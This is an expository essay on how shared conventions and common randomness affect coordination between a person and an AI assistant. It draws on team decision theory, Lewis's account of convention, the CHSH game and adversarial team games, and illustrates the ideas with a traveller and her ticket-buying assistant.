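# What Shared Conventions and Common Randomness Buy in Human-AI Coordination

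## Teams, conventions and shared randomness

A person and an AI system coordinate by choosing actions that fit together. They can often talk it over, but coordination is harder when each has to act before a message could get through, or when asking would be more trouble than it is worth. Economists, philosophers and roboticists have studied versions of this problem, usually between people or between machines.

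Suppose a traveller, Ana, reads on a departure board that her train home is cancelled. Her phone has no signal, but her AI assistant, which can buy tickets for her, has received the same notice. Replacement trains leave from two stations, North and South. Ana has to start walking to one of them now, and the assistant has to buy a non-refundable seat from one of them before the seats run out. Ana gets home if they choose the same station, but otherwise she arrives without a ticket for the train there.

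Ana and the assistant may have agreed last month to use North after any cancellation. If not, both can see the time stamp on the notice, and whether its last digit is odd or even is about as unpredictable as a coin toss. Or the assistant can go by Ana's behaviour. She left from South on her last four trips, and a minute ago her travel card registered at a tram stop on the way there.

The time stamp helps Ana and the assistant only if they already share the rule that even means North. An agreed plan and a shared random signal are therefore different resources, although people often confuse the two, and using the signal requires some agreement first.

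### The team problem

Economists call a situation like Ana's a team problem, meaning that several agents share one objective but have different information. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) lists five components: the members, their decisions, the information each one has, the common objective, and whether the members can communicate.

The formal version is short. There is an unknown state $\theta$ with a known probability distribution. Agent $i$ observes $y_i = \eta_i(\theta)$, which may be only a fragment of the state, and a decision rule $\gamma_i$ turns that observation into an action $u_i = \gamma_i(y_i)$. All the rules taken together make up a joint policy $\gamma$. Every agent receives the same payoff $r$, so the value of a joint policy is

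$$J(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\,r(\gamma_1(\eta_1(\theta)), \dots, \gamma_N(\eta_N(\theta)), \theta)\,\big].$$

This follows the set-up in Meshram (2021), *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, except that Meshram minimises a cost rather than maximising a payoff.

Suppose Ana has a heavy suitcase with probability ½. South suits her better if she has it, because the station has lifts, and North suits her better otherwise, because its trains are faster. Which station suits her is her intent, a fact about what the person wants that she knows and the assistant doesn't. Let the payoff be 2 if they both choose the station that suits her, 1 if they both choose the other one, and 0 if they choose different stations. Ana has four possible decision rules (a station for each of two observations) and the assistant has two, which makes eight joint policies.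 If both always use North, the expected payoff is ½·2 + ½·1 = 1.5. If Ana goes where it suits her and the assistant buys from North, it is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1. Of the other six policies, the best is for both always to use South, which also gives 1.5. So as long as the assistant has no information about the suitcase, Ana does best to ignore it when choosing a station.

In that version, nothing Ana does changes what the assistant observes. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, call such a team static, and call a team dynamic if at least one agent's action affects another's information. Ana's team becomes dynamic once the assistant can see the tram reading before it buys, and the assistant can then learn something about her intent from her movements. Assistance games, in which the person knows the objective and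 the assistant must learn it while helping, build on this possibility.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study organisations. Their discussion paper, Radner and Marschak (1955), *Team Decision Problems*, was published in a journal in 1962, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, says the theory is used to work out who in a team should control which decisions and receive which information, and then to find the efficient decision rules. Radner places it between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games, and recommends it for analysing decentralisation, including in markets. Early applications in the entry's bibliography include airline reservations and a sales organisation. The theory leaves out the separate interests that real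 employees have, which lets it isolate the losses caused by scattered information.

There are two senses in which a joint policy can be "optimal", and they come apart easily. Forget the suitcase and suppose that North is simply the better station:

| | Assistant buys from North | Assistant buys from South |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana walks to North** | 2 | 0 |
| **Ana walks to South** | 0 | 1 |

The best joint policy, which control theorists call team-optimal, is for both to use North. If both use South, the payoff is 1, and it drops to 0 if either Ana or the assistant switches alone. A joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing only its own rule is person-by-person optimal, a term that Yüksel and Saldi treat as a synonym for a Nash equilibrium of the team. Malikopoulos notes that a team optimum is always person-by-person optimal, but that the converse fails in general. A common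 way to look for good policies is to improve one agent's rule at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. If this procedure starts with both using South, it stays there. Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal policy is also team-optimal, chiefly that the team is static and its cost is a smooth convex function of the actions, but a choice between two stations doesn't have a cost of that form.

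### What makes a joint policy a convention

When the suitcase was in play, two joint policies tied for best, so the payoffs don't determine which to use. Each party wants to use whichever one the other is using. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on situations like this in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, two people want to meet, and each must guess where the other will go. In another, a telephone call drops, and one person must call back while the other waits.

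For Lewis, a regularity in how members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) prints the definition in full; in plain words the conditions are:

1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
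4. Everyone wants everyone to follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one followed that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions.

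The second condition matters most, and Lewis says explicitly that the expectation need not be certain. The confidence required depends on the payoffs. In the table above, if Ana assigns probability $p$ to the assistant having bought from South, walking to South is worth $p$ to her and walking to North is worth $2(1-p)$, so she should go South only if $p$ exceeds two thirds. In one of Lewis's own matrices, an agent can lose 26 on a miss but gains 3 on a match, and it needs more than 0.9 confidence before doing its part.

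Lewis's definition does not mention agreement. He left it out deliberately, because W. V. Quine and others had objected that language could not rest on conventions if making the first convention already required a language. On Lewis's account, agreement is an especially effective way to produce the expectations, but precedent can also produce them. A protocol is a convention that the parties have stated explicitly and agreed on before the task starts.

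Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's account of convention, though *Convention for One* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention says what people ought to do, and can survive when few of them do it. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, as in an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge's point seems to apply to software too, since an assistant whose training contained only one way of doing things may still be following a convention. For team problems, it is enough to define a convention as one of several equally workable joint policies, which works because each party expects the other to follow it. For a program, "expects" need only mean that its decision rule suits a partner who also follows the convention.

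One person can have a convention with herself. *Convention for One* describes Kate, who takes a pill if she wakes at night. She can't remember later whether she took it, so she tips the bottle over as a sign to herself. The choice of sign is arbitrary, since an upright bottle could just as well have meant "taken". Team theorists had reached a similar idea in a different way. In the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen's model of dynamic teams, one decision maker who acts twice counts as two agents.

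Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with convention. A focal point is an option that people choose to match each other because it stands out, although its payoff is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has a couple who lose each other in a department store and both head for the coffee bar, since each knows that the other loves cappuccino. They may never have been separated before, so there is no regularity yet, but if it works they may do it again, and Lewis counts precedent as one kind of standing out. (Thomas Schelling's experiments with such cases come later.)

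If Ana instead gives the assistant a standing command to "buy from North whatever I do", it buys from North even when it has good evidence that she is walking to South. Under a convention, that evidence would be a reason to switch. Lewis similarly argues that a promise strong enough to bind a person regardless of what others do gets rid of the coordination problem instead of solving it.

A correlation device draws a joint plan at random and gives each agent its own part, possibly in private. With a traffic light, the lamp is the device and the rule that red means stop is the convention. As Quine remarks in the foreword to Lewis's book, red could have meant go. Some philosophers combine the device and the convention in one definition. Vanderschraaf (1995), in *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, redefines a convention as a correlated equilibrium, roughly a way of acting on a device's signals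 from which no one gains by departing alone, and adds the requirement that everyone wants their intended action to be common knowledge. That definition suits traffic lights well, but it is less convenient for finding out what the lamp and the rule each contribute, which requires treating them separately.

### Kinds of randomness

Random signals differ in who sees them and in whether they carry any news about the state.

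Private randomness consists of random bits that only one agent sees. Ana tosses a coin in her pocket and the assistant runs its own random number generator. Given what the agents have observed, their actions are then independent of each other, which Meshram writes as

$$Q(u \mid y) = \prod_i Q(u_i \mid y_i).$$

Common randomness consists of random bits that all agents see and that are independent of the state. The last digit of the time stamp is an example, because it is unrelated to Ana's suitcase. If Ana and the assistant each flip a private coin to choose between two stations, they choose the same one half the time. With a common coin and an agreed way of reading it, they always choose the same one. Meshram imagines a "coordinator" who gives each agent $i$ a signal $w_i$, where the signals may be correlated with one another but are independent of the state. This setup includes common randomness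 as the case where all the $w_i$ are equal. If they differ, the coordinator acts as a correlation device that gives each agent its own signal.

Other shared signals depend on the state. Meshram calls a source of such signals a "counsellor", who has access to what each agent has observed and sends all of them a common message. Suppose the station's luggage desk posts a notice, visible to Ana and in the assistant's data feed, that it has just checked in a large suitcase under her name. Neither of them could have predicted the notice, so from the outside it looks as random as the time stamp. Unlike the time stamp's digit, however, it tells the assistant something about which station suits her. Anyone making a claim about the value of "shared randomness" therefore has to specify which kind of signal they mean.

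### Two ways to build a robot team

Roboticists who built teams of soccer-playing programs had to choose between having the players agree in advance and having them work things out on the spot. Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, chose advance agreement. In simulated robot soccer, all 22 players shared one unreliable, low-bandwidth channel during play, but a team could synchronise fully before the match and at halftime. Stone and Veloso used those times to set up what they called a locker-room agreement, and every player kept an identical copy of it.

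The agreement defined roles, such as midfielder, and formations, each a set of exactly as many roles as there were players. It fixed the opening formation, who started in which role, and the conditions that would trigger a change of formation during play. It also contained set-plays, which were multi-step plans for recurring situations, each with a condition for starting and conditions for the participants to stop. Players could swap roles as the match went on. Even with identical copies of the agreement, two players could disagree about which formation the team was in, and each could be certain only of its own role. Stone and Veloso therefore designed the players' behaviours to degrade gracefully when their picture of their teammates was out of date. The team reached the semi-finals of the 1997 RoboCup competition, out of 29 entrants, with a total score of 67–9 over six games. We can't tell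 from the tournament record how much of that came from the agreement, but it does show that a fairly elaborate protocol can work in real time.

Eleven years later, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the opposite problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), challenging the field to build an agent that could cooperate well with teammates it had never met. In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a foreign park. The strangers who rush over share a goal but perhaps no language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The paper contrasts this with locker-room agreements, which assume that one group designs the whole team. That assumption may not hold when robots from different developers arrive at the same earthquake, or when a new agent has to work with an old program that nobody can change.

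They also proposed a way to score candidates. An evaluator samples a task, draws a team that can do it from a pool of possible teammates, and removes one member at random. The evaluator puts candidate A in the gap and records the team's score, then does the same with candidate B. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that range of tasks. A different pool could reverse the ranking. The remaining players may already share conventions, since they come from a team that could do the task, and the newcomer has to fit in with those conventions based on what it can observe.

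A person and an AI assistant can agree on conventions beforehand, as a soccer team can, but agreements take effort to make and people forget them. An assistant also has to serve people who have made no agreements with it. One question is when the pair should fix an explicit protocol in advance, and when the assistant can do as well by inferring intent from behaviour. A separate question is whether a random signal that both can see would improve either approach.

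## Why shared random bits add nothing to a team's best fixed plan

Suppose Ana and her assistant have agreed on their best fixed joint plan, and then notice that they can both read the last digit of the time stamp. Using the digit lets them behave in ways that no fixed plan allows, but none of those ways has a higher expected payoff than the plan they already have.

The claim applies to static team problems in which the agents know the probability distribution of the state and share one expected payoff. A joint policy is deterministic if each agent's observation determines its action. In these problems, the best deterministic joint policy achieves the same expected payoff as the best one that uses private or common randomness. Yüksel and Saldi prove this for very general observation and action spaces, and Meshram gives a proof closer to the one below.

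### The averaging argument

Let $w$ be the random signal, independent of the state $\theta$, and let agent $i$ follow a rule $\gamma_i(y_i, w)$ that may use it. Let $J^*$ be the value of the best deterministic joint policy.

1. Fix one value of $w$, say "even". Each agent's rule now depends only on its own observation, so the rules together form a deterministic joint policy, $\gamma^w$.
2. Since $w$ is independent of $\theta$, learning that the digit is even leaves the distribution of $\theta$ unchanged. Given that value of $w$, the team's expected payoff is $J(\gamma^w)$, computed with the original distribution.
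3. The value of the whole randomised policy is the average of these numbers, $\mathbb{E}_w[J(\gamma^w)]$.
4. At least one value $w^*$ does as well as the average or better. The team can agree in advance to act as if the signal were always $w^*$, and then it doesn't need the signal.

In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[J(\gamma^w)\big] \;\le\; J(\gamma^{w^*}) \;\le\; J^*.$$

Agents can always ignore a signal, so having one doesn't lower the best achievable value either, and the two values are equal.

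Private randomness needs no separate proof. As Anantharam (2024) points out in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*, every agent's private coin tosses can be put into one list that all the agents see, with each agent using only its own part. The randomness is then common, but nobody's behaviour changes.

In the suitcase version of Ana's problem, always choosing North and always choosing South both give 1.5, so letting the shared digit choose between them also gives 1.5. In the version where North is the better station, always choosing North gives 2 and always choosing South gives 1. Letting the digit choose gives the average, 1.5, so the pair would do better to ignore it and always choose North. Private coins do worse than the shared digit because they match only half the time, which reduces the result in the suitcase version to 0.75.

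With the digit, the pair can use each station half the time and never miss each other, which no deterministic policy achieves here. In Yüksel and Saldi's geometric description, common randomness adds all the mixtures of deterministic policies to the set of possible behaviours, and the deterministic policies are the corners of the enlarged set. Expected payoff is linear on that set, so no mixture does better than the best deterministic policy.

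Yüksel and Saldi also prove that private randomness does not help in dynamic teams, where one agent's action can affect what another observes. The four steps above also work for a common signal in these teams, provided the signal is independent of all other randomness in the problem. Fixing $w$ still leaves a deterministic joint policy.

### The CHSH game

A small game, much studied in physics, shows the theorem at work and also where it stops. Its name comes from the initials of John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Ana receives a random bit $a$ and the assistant an independent random bit $b$, with all four combinations equally likely. Neither sees the other's bit. Ana answers with a bit $x$, the assistant with a bit $y$, and they win if

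$$x \oplus y = a \wedge b.$$

The left side (XOR) is 0 if the answers are equal and 1 if they differ, and the right side (AND) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. So the players must give the same answer unless both receive a 1, in which case their answers must differ. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, treat this as a cooperative game of incomplete information. The players know the rules and the odds, and can agree on any strategy before the inputs arrive.

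A deterministic joint policy consists of four bits: Ana's answers $x_0$ and $x_1$ to the two possible inputs, and the assistant's answers $y_0$ and $y_1$. To win every time, the pair would need

$$x_0 \oplus y_0 = 0,\quad x_0 \oplus y_1 = 0,\quad x_1 \oplus y_0 = 0,\quad x_1 \oplus y_1 = 1.$$

The XOR of the four left sides is 0, because each bit occurs twice, but the XOR of the right sides is 1. At least one equation must fail, so no fixed plan wins more than 3/4 of the time. Always answering 0 reaches 3/4, since it loses only when both inputs are 1. Of the sixteen fixed plans, eight win with probability 3/4 and eight with probability 1/4.

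If the players use shared coins to choose a plan, their win rate is an average of these numbers, so it still can't exceed 3/4. But the coins let them spread their losses across the inputs. For each of the four input pairs, there is a plan that loses only on that pair. If the players pick one of these four plans with equal probability, they win 3/4 of the time whatever the inputs are, which would matter if an opponent chose the inputs.

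Unlike shared coin flips, a better plan can raise the team's chance of winning. Suppose Ana and the assistant play two CHSH games at once and must win both. Using the best single-game plan in each game wins with probability 9/16. They do better if both answer 0 throughout, except that Ana answers 1 in the first game when both of her inputs are 1, and the assistant answers 1 in the second game when both of its inputs are 1. This plan wins on 10 of the 16 input combinations, which is the best possible. For $n$ simultaneous games, Ambainis (2026) proves in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* that the chance of winning all of them is at most $((1+\sqrt5)/4)^n$, or about $0.809^n$. Earlier work had found plans that come arbitrarily close to that rate. The gain over $0.75^n$ comes entirely from agreeing on a better plan.

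### What entanglement adds

The averaging argument doesn't apply to players who share entangled quantum particles. Suppose each player receives one of two such particles, in the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, before the game. Each measures its particle at an angle that depends on its input and answers with the outcome. The two outcomes then match with probability $\cos^2$ of the difference between the angles.

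In the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, Ana measures at 0° if her input is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. The assistant measures at 22.5° if its input is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. For the three input pairs that call for equal answers, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers are equal with probability $\cos^2 22.5° \approx 0.854$. When both inputs are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the answers differ with the same probability. The players therefore win about 85.4% of the time, and a theorem of Boris Tsirelson shows that no quantum strategy does better.

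The averaging argument fails at its first step, which assumes a value $w$ that determines how each player would answer either input. If the particles carried such a value from the start, the players could win no more than 3/4 of the time. Saldi and Yüksel (2020), in *Geometry of Information Structures, Strategic Measures and Associated Control Topologies*, identify common randomness with the "local hidden variables" that physicists once hoped would explain quantum correlations. John Bell showed that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that no such variable can produce, and Alain Aspect's experiments confirmed the prediction.

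Physicists usually state the limit as an inequality. The correlation for an input pair is the probability of equal answers minus the probability of different answers. $S$ is the sum of the correlations for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), minus the correlation for (1, 1). Under common randomness, $S$ is at most 2. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives the winning probability as $\tfrac12 + S/8$, so this bound is equivalent to the bound of 3/4 on the winning probability. Entanglement raises the maximum of $S$ to $2\sqrt2$.

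That result covers a single round, but Anantharam shows that the advantage can persist in a longer task, where agents have a history to learn from. At every step, Ana sees a row number from 1 to 3 and the assistant sees a column number from 1 to 3. Ana fills her row of a three-by-three grid with entries of +1 or −1 whose product is +1, while the assistant fills its column with entries of +1 or −1 whose product is −1. The reward is +1 if they agree on the cell where the row and column cross, and −1 otherwise. No fixed plan makes them agree every time, because the product of all nine cells would have to be +1 when computed by rows and −1 by columns.

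In Anantharam's task, every combination of row and column has a probability above some small $\delta$ at each step, whatever has happened before. The players must therefore disagree at least a fraction $\delta$ of the time, so their long-run average reward is at most $1 - 2\delta$. This limit holds even if the players have unlimited common randomness and each learns everything the other saw at earlier steps. With two fresh pairs of entangled particles per step, the players always agree and the average reward is 1.

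Anantharam then changes only how the rows and columns are chosen, so that they run through the nine combinations in a fixed cycle. If the players act just once, on a combination drawn at random, they can get at most 7/9 without entanglement and 1 with it. Over a long run this difference disappears, because within two steps each player can work out from its own observations what the other is seeing, and from then on ordinary strategies also earn the full reward. This second example is more useful for Ana, since a phone and its owner don't share entangled particles. It shows that when past observations reveal what the partner sees, inference can do everything entanglement would have done.

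### Is "no-signalling" the same as no communication?

If common randomness can't produce every correlation, it is natural to ask which ones it can produce. Anantharam and Borkar (2007) took up this question in *Common randomness and distributed control*. Ana's action should depend on nothing the assistant sees, and the reverse, which gives two conditions:

$$P(x \mid a, b) = P(x \mid a), \qquad P(y \mid a, b) = P(y \mid b).$$

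Physicists call these the no-signalling conditions. A reasonable conjecture is that agents with enough common randomness can produce any behaviour that satisfies them. Anantharam and Borkar refuted it with an example in which each agent has three possible actions, 0, 1 and 2. Each action has probability 1/3 whatever the inputs, but the inputs determine how the two actions pair up:

| Inputs $(a, b)$ | How the assistant's action $y$ relates to Ana's action $x$ |
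|---|---|
| (0, 1) | $y$ is $x + 1$, with 0 following 2 |
| (1, 1) | $y$ equals $x$ |
| (1, 0) | $y$ is $x$ with 0 and 1 swapped |
| (0, 0) | $y$ is $x$ with 0 and 2 swapped |

With common randomness, the agents follow a deterministic plan for each value of the signal, and each plan must obey all four rows. If Ana plays 0 on input 0, the first row requires the assistant to play 1 on input 1. The second row then requires Ana to play 1 on input 1, and the third requires the assistant to play 0 on input 0. But the last row requires the assistant to play 2 on input 0, which is a contradiction. Ana's other two actions on input 0 lead to contradictions in the same way, so no plan obeys all four rows.

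The Popescu–Rohrlich box is an even starker example, from the CHSH game. This hypothetical device gives each player an answer that looks like a fair coin toss, yet the two answers always satisfy the winning condition. It obeys the no-signalling conditions, but nobody has found anything in nature that behaves like it. The randomness of its answers is essential. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) notes that if Ana always answers 0 to input 0, no strategy that obeys the conditions can win with probability above 3/4.

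Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, ask whether the no-signaling conditions rule out communication. They construct a behaviour that satisfies the conditions and that two agents can produce with a message but not with common randomness alone. A shared signal picks one of three cases with equal probability. In two of them, the agents follow fixed rules that win the CHSH game 3/4 of the time. In the third, Ana tosses a coin for her answer $x$ and sends $x$ and her input $a$ to the assistant, which answers $x \oplus (a \wedge b)$, so they always win. Overall they win 5/6 of the time, more than common randomness allows. The statistics still show no sign of the message, because Ana's coin toss makes the assistant's answer in the third case equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever $a$ is.

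Dhingra and Kulkarni produce the same behaviour without direct messages by using a mediator who sees both inputs and sends both agents a signal that depends on them. They conclude that the conditions constrain only probabilities, so someone who knows just the agents' joint behaviour can't tell whether they communicated. Their example seems to establish this. Saldi and Yüksel had already made a similar distinction in practice. They accept entanglement as a legitimate extension of a team's strategies because it requires no communication, but they use the no-signalling optimum only as a bound on what a team could achieve. A linear program can compute that bound when there are finitely many observations and actions.

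### Coordinators and counsellors

The mediator in that example is close to Meshram's counsellor, whose signal depends on the state. The averaging argument shows that a coordinator, whose signal does not depend on the state, adds nothing. The argument's second step fails for a counsellor because the signal changes what the agents should believe about the state.

Suppose the luggage desk's notice about Ana's suitcase correctly indicates which station suits her with probability $q \ge \tfrac12$. If Ana and the assistant both follow the notice, their expected payoff is $2q + 1\cdot(1-q) = 1 + q$. A perfectly reliable notice is worth 2, and one that is right three times out of four is worth 1.75. At $q = \tfrac12$, the notice is no more informative than a coin flip, and the value falls back to 1.5. Ana should follow the notice even when she knows it is wrong, because the assistant will follow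 it, and meeting at the less suitable station is worth 1 while missing each other is worth 0.

Meshram proves that a signal of this kind never makes the team's best achievable result worse, since the agents can ignore it. It may not make it better either, if the news has no bearing on the decision. At the other extreme, a counsellor who sees everything can simply tell the agents what to do, and as Saldi and Yüksel observe, the problem is then essentially centralised. For the CHSH game, the possibilities compare as follows:

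| What the players have besides an agreed plan | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Private or common coins | 0.75 |
| Entangled particles | about 0.854 |
| A Popescu–Rohrlich box | 1 |
| A message announcing $a \wedge b$ | 1 |

### What the proof takes for granted

The averaging argument requires that the agents share one payoff and that nobody is working against them. An opponent who could predict a fixed plan could exploit it, so unpredictability would then be valuable.

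The result also requires the team to judge plans by expected payoff under a known distribution. Suppose the stations are unchanged, but Ana and the assistant have no idea how likely the heavy suitcase is, and they judge a plan by its expected payoff in the less favourable case. Always using North then scores 1, since she may have the suitcase, and no other fixed plan scores higher. If they both use the time stamp to pick the station, they score 1.5 with or without the suitcase, half a point more than the best fixed plan.

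Replacing the signal with a fixed plan also assumes that each agent has enough memory to remember the plan and carry it out, and that it knows which player it is. In the plan for two simultaneous CHSH games, Ana makes her exception in the first game and the assistant makes its exception in the second. Two identical programs couldn't follow this plan if they had no way to tell which player each one was.

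Finally, both must know which plan they are using. The theorem doesn't determine whether that should be always North or always South in the suitcase version, and if Ana and the assistant each pick one at random, they expect 0.75 instead of 1.5. The time stamp doesn't help if each has to guess whether even means North, because they again expect 0.75.

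## Where shared randomness does pay: opponents, differing interests and limited memory

Shared randomness can help, for different reasons, when a team faces an opponent, when the parties want different things, or when they can't remember their plan.

### An opponent who knows the plan

Suppose a ticket reseller's bot buys every seat at one of the two stations just before Ana's assistant can buy one. Ana gets home only if she and the assistant both choose the other station. Getting home is worth 1, and this example ignores the suitcase. The bot has learned from their habits exactly how they choose, but it can't predict a coin toss.

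Any fixed plan now gives 0, because the bot empties the station they planned to use. If Ana and the assistant each toss a private coin, they both end up at the right station a quarter of the time. If they both see the same coin toss and the bot can't, they always go to the same station, and it is the right one half the time.

The averaging argument breaks down at its last step, because if the pair always acted on the same value of the signal, the bot would notice and empty that station. If $a$ is the opponent's choice and $w$ the signal, then

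$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_w\big[r(\gamma^w, a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[\min_a r(\gamma^w, a)\big].$$

The left side is the team's payoff when the opponent must choose without knowing $w$, and the right side is its payoff when the opponent knows $w$. Here they are ½ and 0, so the coin helps the team only because the bot can't see it. The time stamp on the cancellation notice wouldn't help if the bot received the same notice and knew that even means North. In *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) describes teammates who write several complete plans, seal them in envelopes and pick one at random just before play. Farina adds that they can pick the envelope without talking if they use a common clock to seed a random number generator. If the opponent also had a clock, the teammates would have to keep the seeding rule secret.

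The standard solution concept for such games comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. A team of $k$ players with one common payoff faces an adversary who wants that payoff to be as low as possible. The teammates can agree on their probabilities beforehand, but each must make its own random draw. In a team-maxmin equilibrium they choose the probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_k$ that secure the most against the adversary's best reply:

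$$v_{\text{ind}} = \max_{s_1,\dots,s_k}\ \min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(u_1,\dots,u_k,a)\big], \qquad u_i \sim s_i \text{ independently.}$$

If the team has a correlation device, it can draw its joint action from a single distribution, and the highest expected payoff it can guarantee this way is $v_{\text{cor}}$. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) calls the ratio $v_{\text{cor}}/v_{\text{ind}}$ the price of uncorrelation. For Ana and the reseller it is ½ divided by ¼, or 2.

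Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than a team-maxmin equilibrium does. Some Nash equilibria give it much less. If Ana and the assistant always use North and the bot always empties North, the team gets 0, and neither teammate can do better by switching alone. Agreeing to toss private coins raises the team's payoff to ¼, and using a shared coin instead raises it to ½.

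The order of moves also matters. If the bot had to fix its probabilities first, and Ana and the assistant could see them, at least one station would be free with probability ½ or more. The pair could secure ½ without a shared coin by both going there. A coin would not improve their chances, because the averaging theorem applies again once the opponent's probabilities are fixed. If the bot chooses after them, however, they can secure only ¼ without a shared coin. Farina proves both numbers for an equivalent game with three pennies. In a zero-sum game between two individuals, the order makes no difference, and a shared coin restores that property by letting the team act as one player.

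### How much a shared coin is worth against an opponent

The gap widens with more options. Suppose Ana guards a depot with $m$ gates while her assistant flies a drone. A thief picks a gate, and Ana and the drone catch the thief only if they are both there.

If they draw one gate at random and both go to it, they succeed with probability $1/m$. They can't do better, because a thief who picks a gate at random holds any team to $1/m$. Now suppose they draw separately, with Ana at gate $g$ with probability $x_g$ and the drone there with probability $y_g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

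$$\sum_g \sqrt{x_g y_g} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_g x_g}\,\sqrt{\sum_g y_g} = 1.$$

At least one of the $m$ terms is therefore no larger than $1/m$, so at that gate $x_g y_g \le 1/m^2$. A thief who knows the probabilities will choose that gate. Ana and the drone do best by each choosing a gate uniformly at random, which catches the thief with probability exactly $1/m^2$. With ten gates, they catch the thief 10% of the time with a shared draw and 1% of the time with separate draws.

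Basilico and colleagues prove that the price of uncorrelation is at most $m^{k-1}$ for $k$ teammates with $m$ actions each and payoffs that are never negative, so no game of the same size is worse than this one. With three teammates and ten gates, the loss can reach a factor of 100. For two teammates, the proof shows how to keep part of a correlated plan's value without the device. Ana keeps the probabilities that the plan gave her, and the drone chooses uniformly among the actions the plan ever assigned to it, of which there are at most $m$. Any pair of actions that the plan used with probability $p$ still comes up with probability at least $p/m$, so the team keeps at least $1/m$ of the plan's value whatever the opponent does.

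The typical loss is far smaller, at least in random games. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games of each size, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For two teammates and an adversary, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it was still very close to 1 with four teammates. These figures may overstate the loss, because the solver gave only lower bounds on the value of uncorrelated play.

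The depot game is so much worse because every mismatch there has a payoff of zero. Of the $m^2$ ways to place Ana and the drone, only $m$ can ever catch anyone. In a random game, a "mismatched" pair of actions earns a random payoff like any other pair, so teammates lose little by drawing separately. Basilico and colleagues also suspect that as the number of actions grows, the best strategies tend to use only a few of them, which would leave less to synchronise. But in one family of structured games, simulated price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of possible prices grew, so the 1.15 figure should give a depot manager little reassurance.

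Road networks fall in between. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, study agents who cross a network while interceptors add delays or tolls to roads of their choice. Take $m$ separate roads of length 1, one interceptor who adds a cost $\alpha$ to one road, and a total cost that counts each road once however many agents use it. Agents who draw one road together expect to pay $1 + \alpha/m$. If $\alpha$ is large, the best that $n$ separate agents can do is to draw roads uniformly, and they expect to pay

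$$m\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1m\right)^n\right)\left(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{m}\right),$$

where the first factor is the expected number of different roads they use. For two agents, ten roads and $\alpha = 20$, the shared draw costs 3, separate draws cost 5.7, and a fixed road that the interceptor can predict costs 21. The ratio of 1.9 compares with 10 in the depot game.

In general, Orzech and Rinard show that the price of uncorrelation in these networks grows only in proportion to the number of agents or to the size of the network's smallest cut (the smallest set of roads whose closure would separate the start from the destination), whichever is less. They attribute the difference to the fact that the opposing interceptors can slow a road but not close it.

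### Patrols

Security agencies already use software to randomise patrols. *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014) mentions its use for canine patrols at Los Angeles airport and by the Federal Air Marshal Service. In the usual model, the defender commits to a randomised schedule and the attacker observes it before choosing a target (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011). If there are several defenders, they have to synchronise their random choices. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013) gives the port of Boston as an example where defenders do this imperfectly. The paper's theoretical bounds allow an extremely high loss from miscoordination in the worst case, while its simulations show a smaller but still significant loss. This fits the random-game results only in part, perhaps because security tasks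 penalise gaps in coverage more than random payoffs do.

The obstacle may be organisational. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, give the example of agencies that protect the same site but may not share information. A guard and a drone under one command can coordinate more easily, because the software can draw the night's joint schedule in advance and give Ana her half before the shift starts. They don't need to communicate afterwards, as long as the thief doesn't get hold of the schedule.

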